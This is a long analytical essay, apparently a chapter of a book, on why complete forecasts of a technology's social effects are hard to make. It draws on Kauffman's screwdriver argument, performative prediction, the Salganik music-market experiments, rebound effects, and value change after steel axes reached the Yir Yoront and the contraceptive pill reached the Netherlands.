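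Popper's argument shows that when some of a technology's important effects depend on future discoveries, a forecaster can have no good reason to think a list of those effects is complete, even if the forecaster happens to have listed them all by luck.

### Kauffman's screwdriver

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argues that no algorithm, meaning no fixed step-by-step procedure, can list all the uses of even a familiar object. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks the reader to name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or stab someone. Its owner can tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. The number of uses is indefinite, and the uses, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. Kauffman concludes that, for the same reasons, no algorithm can in general find a new use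 either.

Kauffman calls a system "unprestatable" when nobody can state its range of possibilities in advance. His main example is evolution, because an organism may put an old molecule to a new use and so change what can evolve next. He contrasts this with seven balls on a billiard table. A physicist may fail to predict where the balls will go, but can tell in advance from the table's edges all the places they could go. Kauffman says economies are also unprestatable, and he and his co-authors have since applied the idea to law.

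One of his economic cases comes from a 2011 newspaper story. A man in Tokyo had a new baby and 2,000 books in a tiny flat, so he scanned the books into his iPad and sold them. He then started a business doing the same for other people, for a share of the sale price. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014) adds a longer chain that starts with the Turing machine, a mathematician's idealised computer, and runs through mainframes, personal computers and the web to online selling.

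The two premises do not support so strong a conclusion. A list needs some order, but any order will do. Mathematicians cannot list the positive fractions by size, because there is always another fraction between any two, but they can list first those whose top and bottom numbers add up to 2, then those that add up to 3, and so on. Similarly, a short program can print every string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest and going through each length alphabetically. Given enough time, it will print every finite English sentence that describes a use of a screwdriver, including uses that nobody has thought of yet.

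The program would take too long to run. It would print more than 10^44 strings before reaching "Tie it to a stick to spear fish", which has 31 characters. At a billion strings a second, that would take hundreds of quadrillions of times the present age of the universe. A worse problem is that the program would also print "tie it to a stick to spear fire", and it cannot distinguish the good suggestion from the bad one.

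So Kauffman's claim is false, at least for uses that people can describe, if the list may include entries that aren't real uses. To leave those entries out, the program would have to judge each description as well as print it. Kauffman doesn't prove that no program could do this.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, separates the two tasks mathematically and shows when the judging can become impossible. The model starts from all the detailed states a system could be in. A variable groups those states and leaves out the differences within each group, as temperature leaves out the position of each molecule. Palessandro first asks whether a finite rule can generate every variable that anyone might need, which corresponds to printing the sentences. If one can, the next question is whether any procedure can decide if a given variable will ever matter.

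A complete list is possible in principle for a system with a finite number of states and known, deterministic rules. There are 15 ways to group four states and 115,975 ways to group ten, and the number is finite for any finite number of states. Such a system must also eventually repeat itself, so a search through its future comes to an end.

A complete list can be impossible to produce when a system has infinitely many states. Palessandro constructs two systems with the same states and the same candidate variables. In both, a variable counts as relevant if it is needed to predict a chosen quantity. In the first system, the relevant variables keep changing forever, but in a pattern that can be written down beforehand. The second system carries out computations as it develops, and a variable becomes relevant if and only if a matching computation eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936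 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. So no procedure can pick out all the variables that will ever matter in the second system, even though all the candidates are known from the start.

This is a proof of impossibility, but it applies only loosely to planning. The proof requires unlimited states and a question without a deadline. If someone names a date, they can calculate which variables will matter on that date, even in the second system. A government that asks about the next thirty years has set a deadline, but nobody knows the rules by which societies change or has the computing power to follow them in detail. Palessandro accepts that a lack of computing power alone may make a finite system hopeless in practice.

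In practice, people who list uses put most of their effort into choosing which ones to include. For *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find unusual uses for objects, researchers had a model list six uses for one part of an object at a time, one ordinary and five for emergencies. They told it to describe when each use would fail and to leave out any "too rare or uncommon to be practically meaningful". That filter is sensible for a test, but a forecaster could not rely on it because a use that is rare today may be common in twenty years.

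Selection also matters for judging Kauffman's own examples. In one story, which he admits may be untrue, engineers designing a tractor kept breaking the chassis under a heavy engine, until one of them suggested using the engine block as the chassis. This was a new use, but it hardly changed how tractors affected farm workers. The Tokyo business was small, and an entry such as "people will replace their paper books with files" would have covered most of its social effect. Online selling is a better example for Kauffman, because it changed shopping, warehouses and town centres, and someone thinking about the Turing machine in 1936 had no obvious way to foresee it.

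Effects for which nobody has a concept are harder to list. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, borrow a scale with three grades of novelty. The mildest is a new value of a familiar quantity, such as higher unemployment. The second is a new kind of thing that fits the existing model, such as a new occupation. The most radical is novelty that people cannot explain until they change the theory itself.

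Even then, ordinary words may be enough to describe the effect. The Durham managers had no concept of "made work", but the printing program would eventually print the plain English sentence "each group leaves jobs for the next, and is paid for clearing up after the last". A manager reading the output, however, would have had no reason to stop at that sentence. Decision theorists call this condition unawareness and distinguish it from uncertainty about how likely something is.

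Devereaux and Koppl derive that no one inside an open-ended system can ever have a set of beliefs that exactly matches the truths about it. But they assume that the system is open-ended, so their result cannot establish whether a particular society is open-ended in their sense over a particular period.

Kauffman's more recent work distinguishes AI systems from living things. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but are not unprestatable. This claim is about the systems themselves. By the screwdriver argument, the uses people find for them would be as hard to list as those of any other tool.

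### Technologies in combination

The Tokyo business depended on a tablet computer, small flats and people with too many books. Many effects need several things to come together like this, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. For *n* technologies:

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

groups of two or more = 2^*n* − *n* − 1

Ten technologies form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups. A team that spent one working day on each combination would finish the 45 pairs in nine weeks and the 1,013 groups in about four years. The 1,048,555 groups would take about four thousand years.

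Most of these combinations presumably do nothing worth listing. A pair needs an entry of its own only if the two technologies together do something beyond the sum of what each does alone:

interaction = effect of both − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

Suppose that cars alone would lead 10,000 households to leave a city, and telephones alone would lead 2,000. If the two together lead 12,000 to leave, the separate entries for cars and telephones cover the whole effect. If 20,000 leave, the list also needs an entry for the pair to account for the extra 8,000.

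Counting the possible groups doesn't show how many of them have an interaction of that sort, which is a question of fact. If one group in a hundred does, ten technologies add about ten entries to the list and twenty add more than ten thousand. If only pairs interact, and only one pair in ten does, ten technologies add four or five entries and twenty add nineteen. Ogburn believed that inventions multiply because the possible combinations increase faster than the elements, but he also thought that the growth flattens out from time to time. This suggests that people find a use for only a small part of what they could combine.

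Small effects can also add up without any interaction. According to Godin, Ogburn and Gilfillan concluded in 1933 that a group of similar inventions may have an appreciable influence even if each one's influence is negligible. A forecaster who considers inventions one at a time could dismiss each of them and miss their combined effect. This mistake is fairly easy to avoid, because the forecaster can start from an institution, such as the family or the city, and ask what is affecting it.

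Machines also combine with rules and habits, which adds to the number of combinations. At Durham, the conveyor had different effects with fourteen paynotes than with one. The number is still finite, and a person with good judgement can dismiss most combinations without spending a day on each. Checking them all would take too much work, but that doesn't mean the important ones can't be found.

### Do the effects fade?

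A list could end early if an invention's influence weakens with each further effect, as Ogburn suggested. He compared an invention to a billiard ball that strikes another ball, which strikes another, "until the force is spent". Other causes also contribute at each step. In an example that Godin quotes, if the invention is one of four influences on the first indirect change, it accounts for a quarter of that change. If six more influences act on the next change, the invention's share falls to a tenth.

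That is compatible with his view that indirect effects are greater than direct ones, because a chain of effects usually branches. Suppose the direct effect has a size of 1, and every effect causes three more, each a quarter the size of the effect that caused it.

| Step | Number of effects | Size of each | Combined size | Share of the grand total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
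| First indirect | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 44% |
| Second indirect | 9 | 1/16 | 0.56 | 58% |
| Third indirect | 27 | 1/64 | 0.42 | 68% |
| Fourth indirect | 81 | 1/256 | 0.32 | 76% |

The combined size at each step is three-quarters of the one before, so the grand total is

1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + (3/4)³ + … = 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4

The total is four times the direct effect, although every indirect effect is smaller than the one that caused it. A forecaster who stopped after the second indirect step would list 13 effects and miss (3/4)³, or 42 percent, of the total. To capture 90 percent, the forecaster would have to follow seven indirect steps and list 3,280 effects, most of them less than a ten-thousandth as large as the direct one.

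The list of 13 is complete if an effect has to be at least a twentieth as large as the direct one to count as important. But the effects it leaves out add up to nearly half of the total, and Ogburn's point about groups of small inventions suggests that the total often matters.

The result is also very sensitive to the rate of fading. If each of the three effects is 0.4 times as large as its cause, their combined size rises by a fifth at every step, and the total grows without limit. After ten indirect steps the total is 32 times the direct effect, although each effect at that step is only about a ten-thousandth as large as the direct one. The total stays finite only if each effect is less than a third as large as its cause. If each is a tenth as large, less than 3 percent of the total lies beyond the second indirect step, and a short list would work well. Nobody can measure social effects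 accurately enough to tell a ratio of 0.25 from one of 0.4.

No real total can grow without limit, because a society has only so many people and jobs. Effects can also cancel one another, which the sum does not account for, and people may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. Some chains of effects form loops, as the delays and neglected repairs did at Durham, so the influence does not always fade like that of a billiard ball. Ogburn's reply works well for technologies whose effects spread to few other areas and weaken quickly, but he assumed this weakening without measuring it.

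### Coverage against content

Full coverage alone is easy to achieve. "Effects on work" and "effects on everything else" together include every effect of any technology. Ogburn and Gilfillan's eleven headings for radio could also cover any effect, because one of them was "Miscellaneous".

Such headings have little content. Popper judged a scientific theory by what it forbids, and the same test works for entries on a list. "Radio will affect politics" is compatible with a livelier democracy, with the Nazi takeover of German broadcasting and with anything in between, so a legislator can't tell from it what to prepare for. "One party may seize the transmitters and sell cheap receivers" excludes most of these outcomes and suggests a precaution, such as dividing up control of the transmitters, but it is also much more likely to be wrong about any given country.

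This follows from a rule of probability, that adding a detail can never make a forecast more likely. Suppose a new machine has a 95 percent chance of changing employment in some trade. Suppose also that there is a 60 percent chance that any change will be a loss, a 50 percent chance that a loss will exceed a tenth of the jobs, and a 50 percent chance that so large a loss will come within five years. The forecast that gives all these details then has a probability of

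0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

To get back to 95 percent, the forecaster must add a separate entry for every other way employment might change. If each entry must specify who is affected, how, by how much and when, and each of these has five possible answers, one broad category becomes 625 specific entries, nearly all of which will turn out false.

Some vagueness does no harm. A hospital that buys a generator does not need to list every possible cause of a power cut, because the generator deals with nearly all of them. In Palessandro's models, two states are equivalent when they lead to the same predictions for the chosen quantity. A planner can likewise put two futures under one entry when the same precaution suits both. But the planner has to know which futures a precaution suits, and may be wrong about an effect nobody has thought of.

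A narrower impossibility claim than Popper's or Kauffman's survives these objections. If some of a technology's important effects over a given period will depend on discoveries not yet made, or on distinctions people have not yet learnt to draw, then nobody can have good grounds in advance for believing that a list of its important effects is complete. This applies to lists that are specific enough to act on and do not bury the true entries among false ones. Whether important effects will depend on such advances is a question of fact. Some almost certainly will for a technology that changes a whole society over several decades, and probably none will for a new pay scheme at one colliery over the next year. The claim does not imply that any particular effect is unforeseeable, and a forecaster could still list most of what will matter.

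## How do people's reactions change the effects?

Unlike the billiard balls in Ogburn's comparison, people can choose how they react, and their choices can make a forecast wrong even if it was right about the machine. They may hear the forecast and act on it, copy one another, or use the money or safety a technology gives them to do more than before.

### When people hear the forecast

Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can change what they predict. If a newspaper predicts heavy traffic on the coast road, enough drivers may stay at home to leave the road clear. A forecast is self-defeating when it proves false because people heard it and acted on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this danger makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. If a forecaster adjusted a forecast to allow for the public's reaction, people would react to the adjusted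 forecast too, so each adjustment would require another.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that this conclusion does not follow. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which cannot change events because the public never hears them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, put the problem as an equation, in which the response function *R* turns a published forecast *ŷ* into an outcome *y*:

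*y* = *R*(*ŷ*)

A public forecast comes true if the outcome equals the number published, so that *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*).

Suppose that 80 percent of the farms in a district would buy a new harvester if they heard no forecast. A farmer who expects the neighbours to buy one can plan to hire theirs instead, so each percentage point in a published forecast puts off half a point of buyers:

adoption = 0.8 − 0.5 × published forecast

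A forecaster who privately expects 80 percent is right, but publishing 80 percent produces only 40 percent. Publishing 40 percent would produce 60 percent. To find the forecast that survives publication, the forecaster solves

*F* = 0.8 − 0.5*F*, which gives *F* = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.533

Publishing 53.3 percent produces 53.3 percent.

In this district, trial and error would also work. A forecaster who published each year's result as the next year's forecast would go from 80 to 40, 60, 50 and 55, and gradually approach 53.3. Suppose that farmers elsewhere react three times as strongly, so that adoption is 0.95 − 1.5 × the forecast and never falls below zero. A forecast of 38 percent comes true there, but a forecaster who starts at 40 and uses the same method gets 35, 42.5, 31.3 and 48.1, and ends up swinging between 0 and 95. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) corrects a philosopher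 who thought that their theorem needed such a series to settle down. It doesn't, because their forecaster can solve the equation before publishing anything.

Voters who all react to the same poll can overshoot in a similar way. In the elections modelled in *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026), one round of reactions typically produces a stable contest between the two leaders in the poll, but some electorates cycle instead of settling.

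A simple drawing shows Simon's argument for why a correct forecast exists. The published forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome runs up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every forecast that comes true. The response curve must start on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and finish on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

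A curve with a break can go from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Suppose the government will require a licence for harvesters if the published forecast of the share of farms buying one is above 50 percent. If the forecast is 50 percent or less, 70 percent of farms buy a harvester, and if it is higher, only 30 percent do. Every forecast up to 50 percent is then too low and every higher one is too high, so no published forecast can be correct. Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff.

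The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement* that Simon's theorem cannot apply to choices, because choices are discrete. He was right about small groups. If there are ten farms, adoption can be 50 or 60 percent but never 53.3. With ten thousand farms the rounding hardly matters, as long as farmers change their minds at different points. If they all respond to one signal, such as the licensing rule, the jump remains however many farms there are.

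Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the world normally met their conditions. But in *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When nobody knows the response

Even if a correct forecast exists, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that finding it requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If each point in the forecast for the harvester puts off only 0.3 points of buyers, publishing a forecast of 53.3 percent leads 64 percent to buy.

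When forecasters are unsure how people will react, it can make sense to publish a number they expect to be wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) traces this to a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the farmers are equally likely to ignore the forecast or to lower adoption by one point for each point forecast. If the forecast is 53.3 percent, adoption will be either 80 or 26.7 percent, so the forecast is right on average but always wrong by 26.7 points. If the forecast is 48 percent, adoption will be either 80 or 32 percent. The average outcome is then 56 percent, so the forecast is biased, but the average squared error falls from 711 to 640 because a lower forecast changes adoption less if the farmers react.

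Pollsters have studied reactions to forecasts for decades without agreeing even on their direction. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) cited a review that found no evidence of large net effects of polls on elections, although small ones were possible. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that political scientists still dispute whether leaders usually pull further ahead or lose ground. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) linked moves towards the leader to mental shortcuts and moves towards the underdog to concerns about fairness, so the same poll could push two voters in opposite directions.

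Past forecasting errors do not easily show how people responded to the forecasts either. Suppose a betting market gives a candidate an 85 percent chance and the candidate loses. The market may have been wrong from the start, or its forecast may have led the candidate's supporters to stay home. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that observers cannot tell which happened, because they never see the same election without the forecast. Gilfillan's definition of an effect has the same problem.

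The 1954 results are also limited in scope. In a conclusion that Rochberg quotes at length, Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is, and they thought the main difficulties lay in private prediction. They assume that the forecaster already knows which quantity to predict. A forecaster can therefore use the theorem to adjust the prediction of a listed effect for the public's reaction, but not to find effects that nobody has thought of.

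### Performative prediction

In 2020 Perdomo and three colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. A bank's software predicts who will repay a loan, for example, and the interest rate it leads the bank to charge affects who does repay. Perdomo and his colleagues described this with a distribution map, *D*, which assigns to each predictor *f* the data *D*(*f*) that people generate once it is in use. They then measured a predictor by its performance on those data:

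performative risk of *f* = average loss of *f* on *D*(*f*)

The loss measures how bad the result is, for example by squared error. A predictor is *stable* if no other predictor would have done better on the data that its use produced. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when each predictor is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a method for finding stable predictors for yes-or-no outcomes, even when a small change in a forecast can cause a sudden large change in people's response. The method publishes forecasts chosen partly at random and learns from the results. Quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves its error. The method could work well for a hospital with thousands of similar patients, but it is much less useful for a technology that a country adopts only once.

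A forecaster can also meet the usual standard of accuracy and still be useless. Perdomo imagines an event whose probability is one point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right. But if the forecaster randomly publishes either 50 percent or slightly more, the average forecast almost exactly matches how often the event happens. People learn nothing from these forecasts, because they are always about 50 percent. Publishing 0 percent would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time and cut the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.01.

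The more accurate forecaster in this example has pushed people into behaving predictably, which may be good or bad for them. A company could do the same for profit, a danger that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses as "performative power". The review also notes that some forecasts are meant to influence what happens. A doctor who predicts an illness in time to prevent it has succeeded, even though the prediction was false.

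It is more useful for a planner to forecast what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Suppose a wave of infections will come if the government does nothing but not if it acts. An unconditional forecast will prove false either way, because the government will act if a wave is forecast and do nothing if no wave is forecast. But the forecast "a wave if you do nothing, no wave if you act" stays true whatever the government does.

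A conditional forecast works only if it affects the outcome solely through the action it names. If people read the forecast and stay at home on their own, the forecaster needs another condition to cover that. Conditional forecasts are also as hard to score as the Office of Technology Assessment's comparisons of policies. Even so, the Covid example is a good reason to write listed effects as conditionals, as in the colliery pay example.

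### When people copy one another

Copying can make an outcome unpredictable even if nobody publishes a forecast. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested this by running the same small market several times. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

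The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in each independent group. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the website listed them by popularity for people in the eight worlds, which made other people's choices much more noticeable.

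In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second run. Duncan Watts later gave the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th among people choosing independently, first in one of the worlds and 40th in another.

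Some results were still predictable. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality, and better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A forecaster could also have confidently predicted that a few songs would get a large share of the downloads, but not which ones.

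Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the experiment with 2,930 other people, 63 percent of them aged 35 or over, and found much the same result. *Leading the Herd astray* describes another version, in which the researchers reversed the popularity rankings for 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so quality limited the copying somewhat.

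The researchers concluded that learning more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this uncertainty, because the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of people. In a simple model of how this can happen, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Every final split is equally likely, so even a forecaster who knows the rule cannot predict which song will win or by how much. If the newcomers tossed coins instead, each song would end up with close to half the downloads.

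In the same model, though, a forecaster who waits can predict the result much better. If the first 100 downloads split 60 to 40, the leading song has about a 95 percent chance of finishing with between 50 and 70 percent of the market. By then, people have already made the early choices that decided the result.

Salganik and colleagues expected copying to be stronger in real markets, where people talk to one another and companies advertise. It may be stronger still for technologies such as the telephone, which is of little use until other people have one. Copying matters more for a list of effects when the rival technologies differ more. If two makes of harvester do the same work, a forecaster can predict most of their effects on farming without knowing which will sell. But a forecaster does need to know whether a city will settle on cars or trams, because the streets, suburbs and accidents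 will all differ.

### When people use the savings to do more

A more efficient machine makes an activity cheaper, so people may do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that fails to appear:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

If a more efficient engine is expected to save a driver 100 gallons of petrol a year, but the driver uses 20 of them on extra trips, the rebound is 20 percent. In 2007, the economists Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender estimated the rebound for American drivers, using state data from 1966 to 2001. The long-run rebound was about 22 percent over the whole period, but about 11 percent at the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001. It fell mainly because people had grown richer and the cost of petrol mattered less to them.

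These figures cover only extra driving, but the dispute is mostly about other effects. A driver may spend the money saved on a flight, which also burns fuel. Lower demand for petrol may reduce its price and encourage other people to use more. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, which would be a rebound of more than 100 percent. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues replied to modern versions of this argument in "The rebound effect is overplayed" (2013). They estimated that changes in people's behaviour cancel 5 to 30 percent of the expected saving, and that all the effects together cancel no more than 60 percent. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed studies of whole economies in 2021 and concluded that the rebound may cancel more than half of the expected saving.

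The two reviews overlap, and neither supports the view that efficiency improvements usually backfire. But researchers have to rely more on models as they include wider effects, because nobody can observe the same economy without the improvement. The estimate for driving is therefore much firmer than any estimate for a whole economy.

A rebound can reverse an effect as well as shrink it. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a shirt. If people then buy 30 percent more shirts, the total labour needed falls to 0.5 × 1.3 = 65 percent of what it was. If they buy two and a half times as many, it rises to 125 percent. A forecaster who understood the machine perfectly could still be wrong about whether it would add or remove jobs.

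People may also offset a gain in safety by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had done this in response to compulsory safety equipment, and that it had cancelled the whole benefit in lives saved. Later studies have mostly found a much smaller reaction.

Better data would help most with the rebound, at least for a familiar activity such as driving, because researchers can measure how people respond when its cost falls. Data on past reactions would also help with self-defeating forecasts. If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some point, a forecaster who understands this can keep the forecast private or make it conditional. Copying is the hardest of the three problems, because even a forecaster who knew the products and the public thoroughly before the launch could give only the odds of each outcome.

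## What happens when a technology changes the values used to judge it?

A technology can change what people think is right or worth having, as well as what they do. This is a problem for anyone listing harms and benefits, because telling them apart takes a standard, and the technology may alter the standard. Suppose a town is considering street cameras that would add 3 units of safety and take away 2 units of privacy. If the residents care twice as much about a unit of privacy as about a unit of safety, the balance is

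3 − (2 × 2) = −1

and the cameras do more harm than good. If the residents get used to the cameras and come to care equally about both, the same effects give 3 − 2 = +1. The planner forecast both effects correctly, but the verdict has reversed.

### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp did fieldwork between 1933 and 1935 with Aboriginal groups on Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. In *Human Problems in Technological Change*, Sharp (1952) described what happened when missionaries gave one of these groups, the Yir Yoront, large numbers of steel axes.

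The Yir Yoront had used stone axes for firewood, huts, hunting and making other tools. Their flat country had no suitable stone, so the axe heads came from quarries 400 miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners who passed spears the other way. A Yir Yoront man gave about a dozen spears for one axe head, while a man 150 miles further south gave only one. Partners treated each other as older and younger brothers, and did most of their trading at large ceremonies in the dry season.

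Only men made and owned the axes, although women used them more. A woman borrowed her husband's axe, or her father's or older brother's, and never called it "my axe". Boys and young men borrowed from older men too, so every loan reminded both people which of them was senior. The axe was also a religious totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, meaning that stories linked it to the clan's ancestors, and only men of that clan could represent it in ceremonies. The Yir Yoront believed that the present world reproduced the world of the ancestors.

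Europeans assumed that steel axes would save time and improve living conditions. Sharp found that the axes did some jobs better and lasted longer, but had no practical effect on the standard of living. People used any time saved for sleep.

The larger effects came from how the missionaries distributed the axes. They gave them to women, young men and even children, and a woman with one did call it "my" axe. An older man who distrusted the mission might have only a stone axe and want to borrow a steel one from his wife or son. A trading partner who could get steel more easily had less reason to defer to his "older brother", and people had less reason to put effort into the ceremonies where they used to trade. As with the conveyor at Durham, much depended on the arrangements around the tool. If the missionaries had given every axe to an older man, women would still have had to borrow.

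The missionaries thought it entirely good that more people had axes. An older man could reasonably have listed the same change as a harm. The axes also changed how many people were likely to take each side, because women and young men who owned one had gained some independence and might not want to give it up.

Sharp expected the effects on belief to be the most serious. No ancestral story accounted for steel axes or the many other European goods, and he predicted that the Yir Yoront would abandon their totemic beliefs altogether. The steel axe, he wrote, was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He also warned that many other changes were happening at the same time and that nobody could isolate the axe's effects.

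The anthropologist Taylor later tested the prediction. *Goods and Gods* describes the fieldwork he began in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that included several of the groups Sharp had studied. Church records seemed to support Sharp's prediction, since some 270 people had been baptised. But adults and children could still recite their main totems, and mourning ceremonies still followed the old view of the world. Men also still owned the axes, which women had to borrow.

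The people of Edward River had adjusted their stories. In a new one, God taught the ancestors to read and let them use guns, but they found the lessons too hard, gave everything back and kept their spears. Someone had apparently added four sentences to an older story about a burning hut to explain where white people and other races came from. People also didn't feel they had to own a story for everything. When Taylor asked about wild pigs, an informant said there must be a story somewhere, probably belonging to a white man.

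Taylor traces the failed prediction to Sharp's record of more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, the totems would have numbered about 5,000, covering practically everything in the Yir Yoront's world and leaving no room for European goods. Taylor could not collect lists nearly as long. He thinks the totems were labels for events in the stories that justified each clan's claim to its land, and a steel axe did not threaten those claims.

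This was not an exact retest, because many of the Yir Yoront lived at another mission 65 km away. Some customs had also ended. The last big initiation ceremony at Edward River took place in 1946, and people had given up the rites for increasing food species because most of their food now came from a store. The upset that Sharp saw over who owned axes may have been real but temporary. His observations are good evidence that a tool can disturb people's roles and expectations within a few years, but his forecast shows the risk of assuming that the disturbance will keep growing.

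### The contraceptive pill

When the pill reached the Netherlands in about 1963, the prevailing sexual morality was conservative. By 1976, 40 percent of Dutch women were using it, and over the following decades sex outside marriage became widely accepted. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) cites an analysis in which effective contraception cuts the risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 percent a year to less than 5 percent. The lower risk removed one of the main practical reasons for the taboo on sex outside marriage.

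The lower risk is probably only part of the explanation, since people had used condoms for centuries. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) adds several other causes. Many Dutch people's private values had begun to shift before the pill arrived, although the public norm had not. Such a gap can last a long time if everyone obeys a norm because they believe everyone else supports it. The pill was also less embarrassing to use, because women could take it for medical reasons and didn't have to take it right when they had sex. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives because failures might lead to abortions, and the pill largely met that objection. The pill seems to have sped up a change already under way. Nobody can say by how much, because measuring an effect as Gilfillan defines it would require comparison with a Netherlands without the pill.

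The doctors had good reason to expect fewer abortions, but according to the Dutch researcher Evert Ketting, whom van de Poel cites, the rate did not change much. Ketting's explanation is that the pill led people to think of pregnancy as something they could plan, which made them less willing to accept an accidental one. The number of abortions depends on two things:

abortions = unplanned pregnancies × share of them that end in abortion

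Suppose there are 1,000 unplanned pregnancies and 100 of them, or 10 percent, end in abortion. If the pill halves the number of unplanned pregnancies but the share ending in abortion doubles, there are still 100 abortions. A doctor who knew exactly how reliable the pill was would have got the forecast wrong by assuming that attitudes would stay the same. The evidence for this explanation is not strong, because abortion was mostly illegal in the Netherlands in 1963, which makes the earlier rate hard to know.

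Danaher and Sætra report another indirect effect, which the economist Marina Adshade proposed. Once contraception had made sex outside marriage acceptable, some unmarried couples had children because their contraception failed or they used none. As such births became more common, the stigma faded. If Adshade is right, contraception helped make births outside marriage respectable, an effect few people in 1960 would have predicted.

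### Hard and soft impacts

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra distinguishes the "hard" impacts of a technology from its "soft" ones. Hard impacts are measurable, nearly everyone regards them as harmful, and the technology clearly causes them. An example is the blood clots that the pill causes in a small number of women. Soft impacts include changes in roles, norms and relationships. They are difficult to measure, people disagree about whether they are good, and users help cause them. Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder argued in 2012 that engineers and officials accept responsibility for hard impacts but tend to treat soft ones as a private matter.

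An official assessment of the pill could therefore have described its medical risks accurately and still left out most of what people now remember it for. But the two kinds of impact are not fully separate. The number of abortions is as measurable as the number of blood clots, but according to Ketting it depended on a change in attitudes.

Danaher and Sætra describe six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and habits. In the table below, the first two affect decisions, the next three affect relationships, and the last affects perception.

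| What the technology changes | Example | Possible change in morality |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators keep a body working after the brain has stopped | Doctors accept "brain death" and the use of the organs |
| The cost of a choice | Reliable contraception | Sex outside marriage becomes acceptable |
| Who can have a relationship | Long-distance communication, AI companions | People feel obligations to distant strangers, or ask what they owe a machine |
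| What people expect of one another | Email on phones | Workers feel they must reply at night, and some countries restrict this |
| The balance of power | Car prices on the internet | Sellers deal more honestly with buyers |
| How people see a situation | Ultrasound images | Parents see a foetus as a possible patient |

The steel axes worked through at least three of these mechanisms at once, by giving women a new option, changing who had to ask whom, and weakening the older men's power. A forecaster could use the table as a checklist, but it doesn't show which direction a change will take. Ultrasound images probably strengthened the convictions of people who already thought a foetus deserved protection, while others came to see it as a patient whose birth they might decide to prevent. Some researchers think washing machines freed women to take paid jobs, while others think they raised standards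 of cleanliness and kept women at home doing more laundry, which would be a rebound effect. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these accounts or claim that their list of mechanisms is complete.

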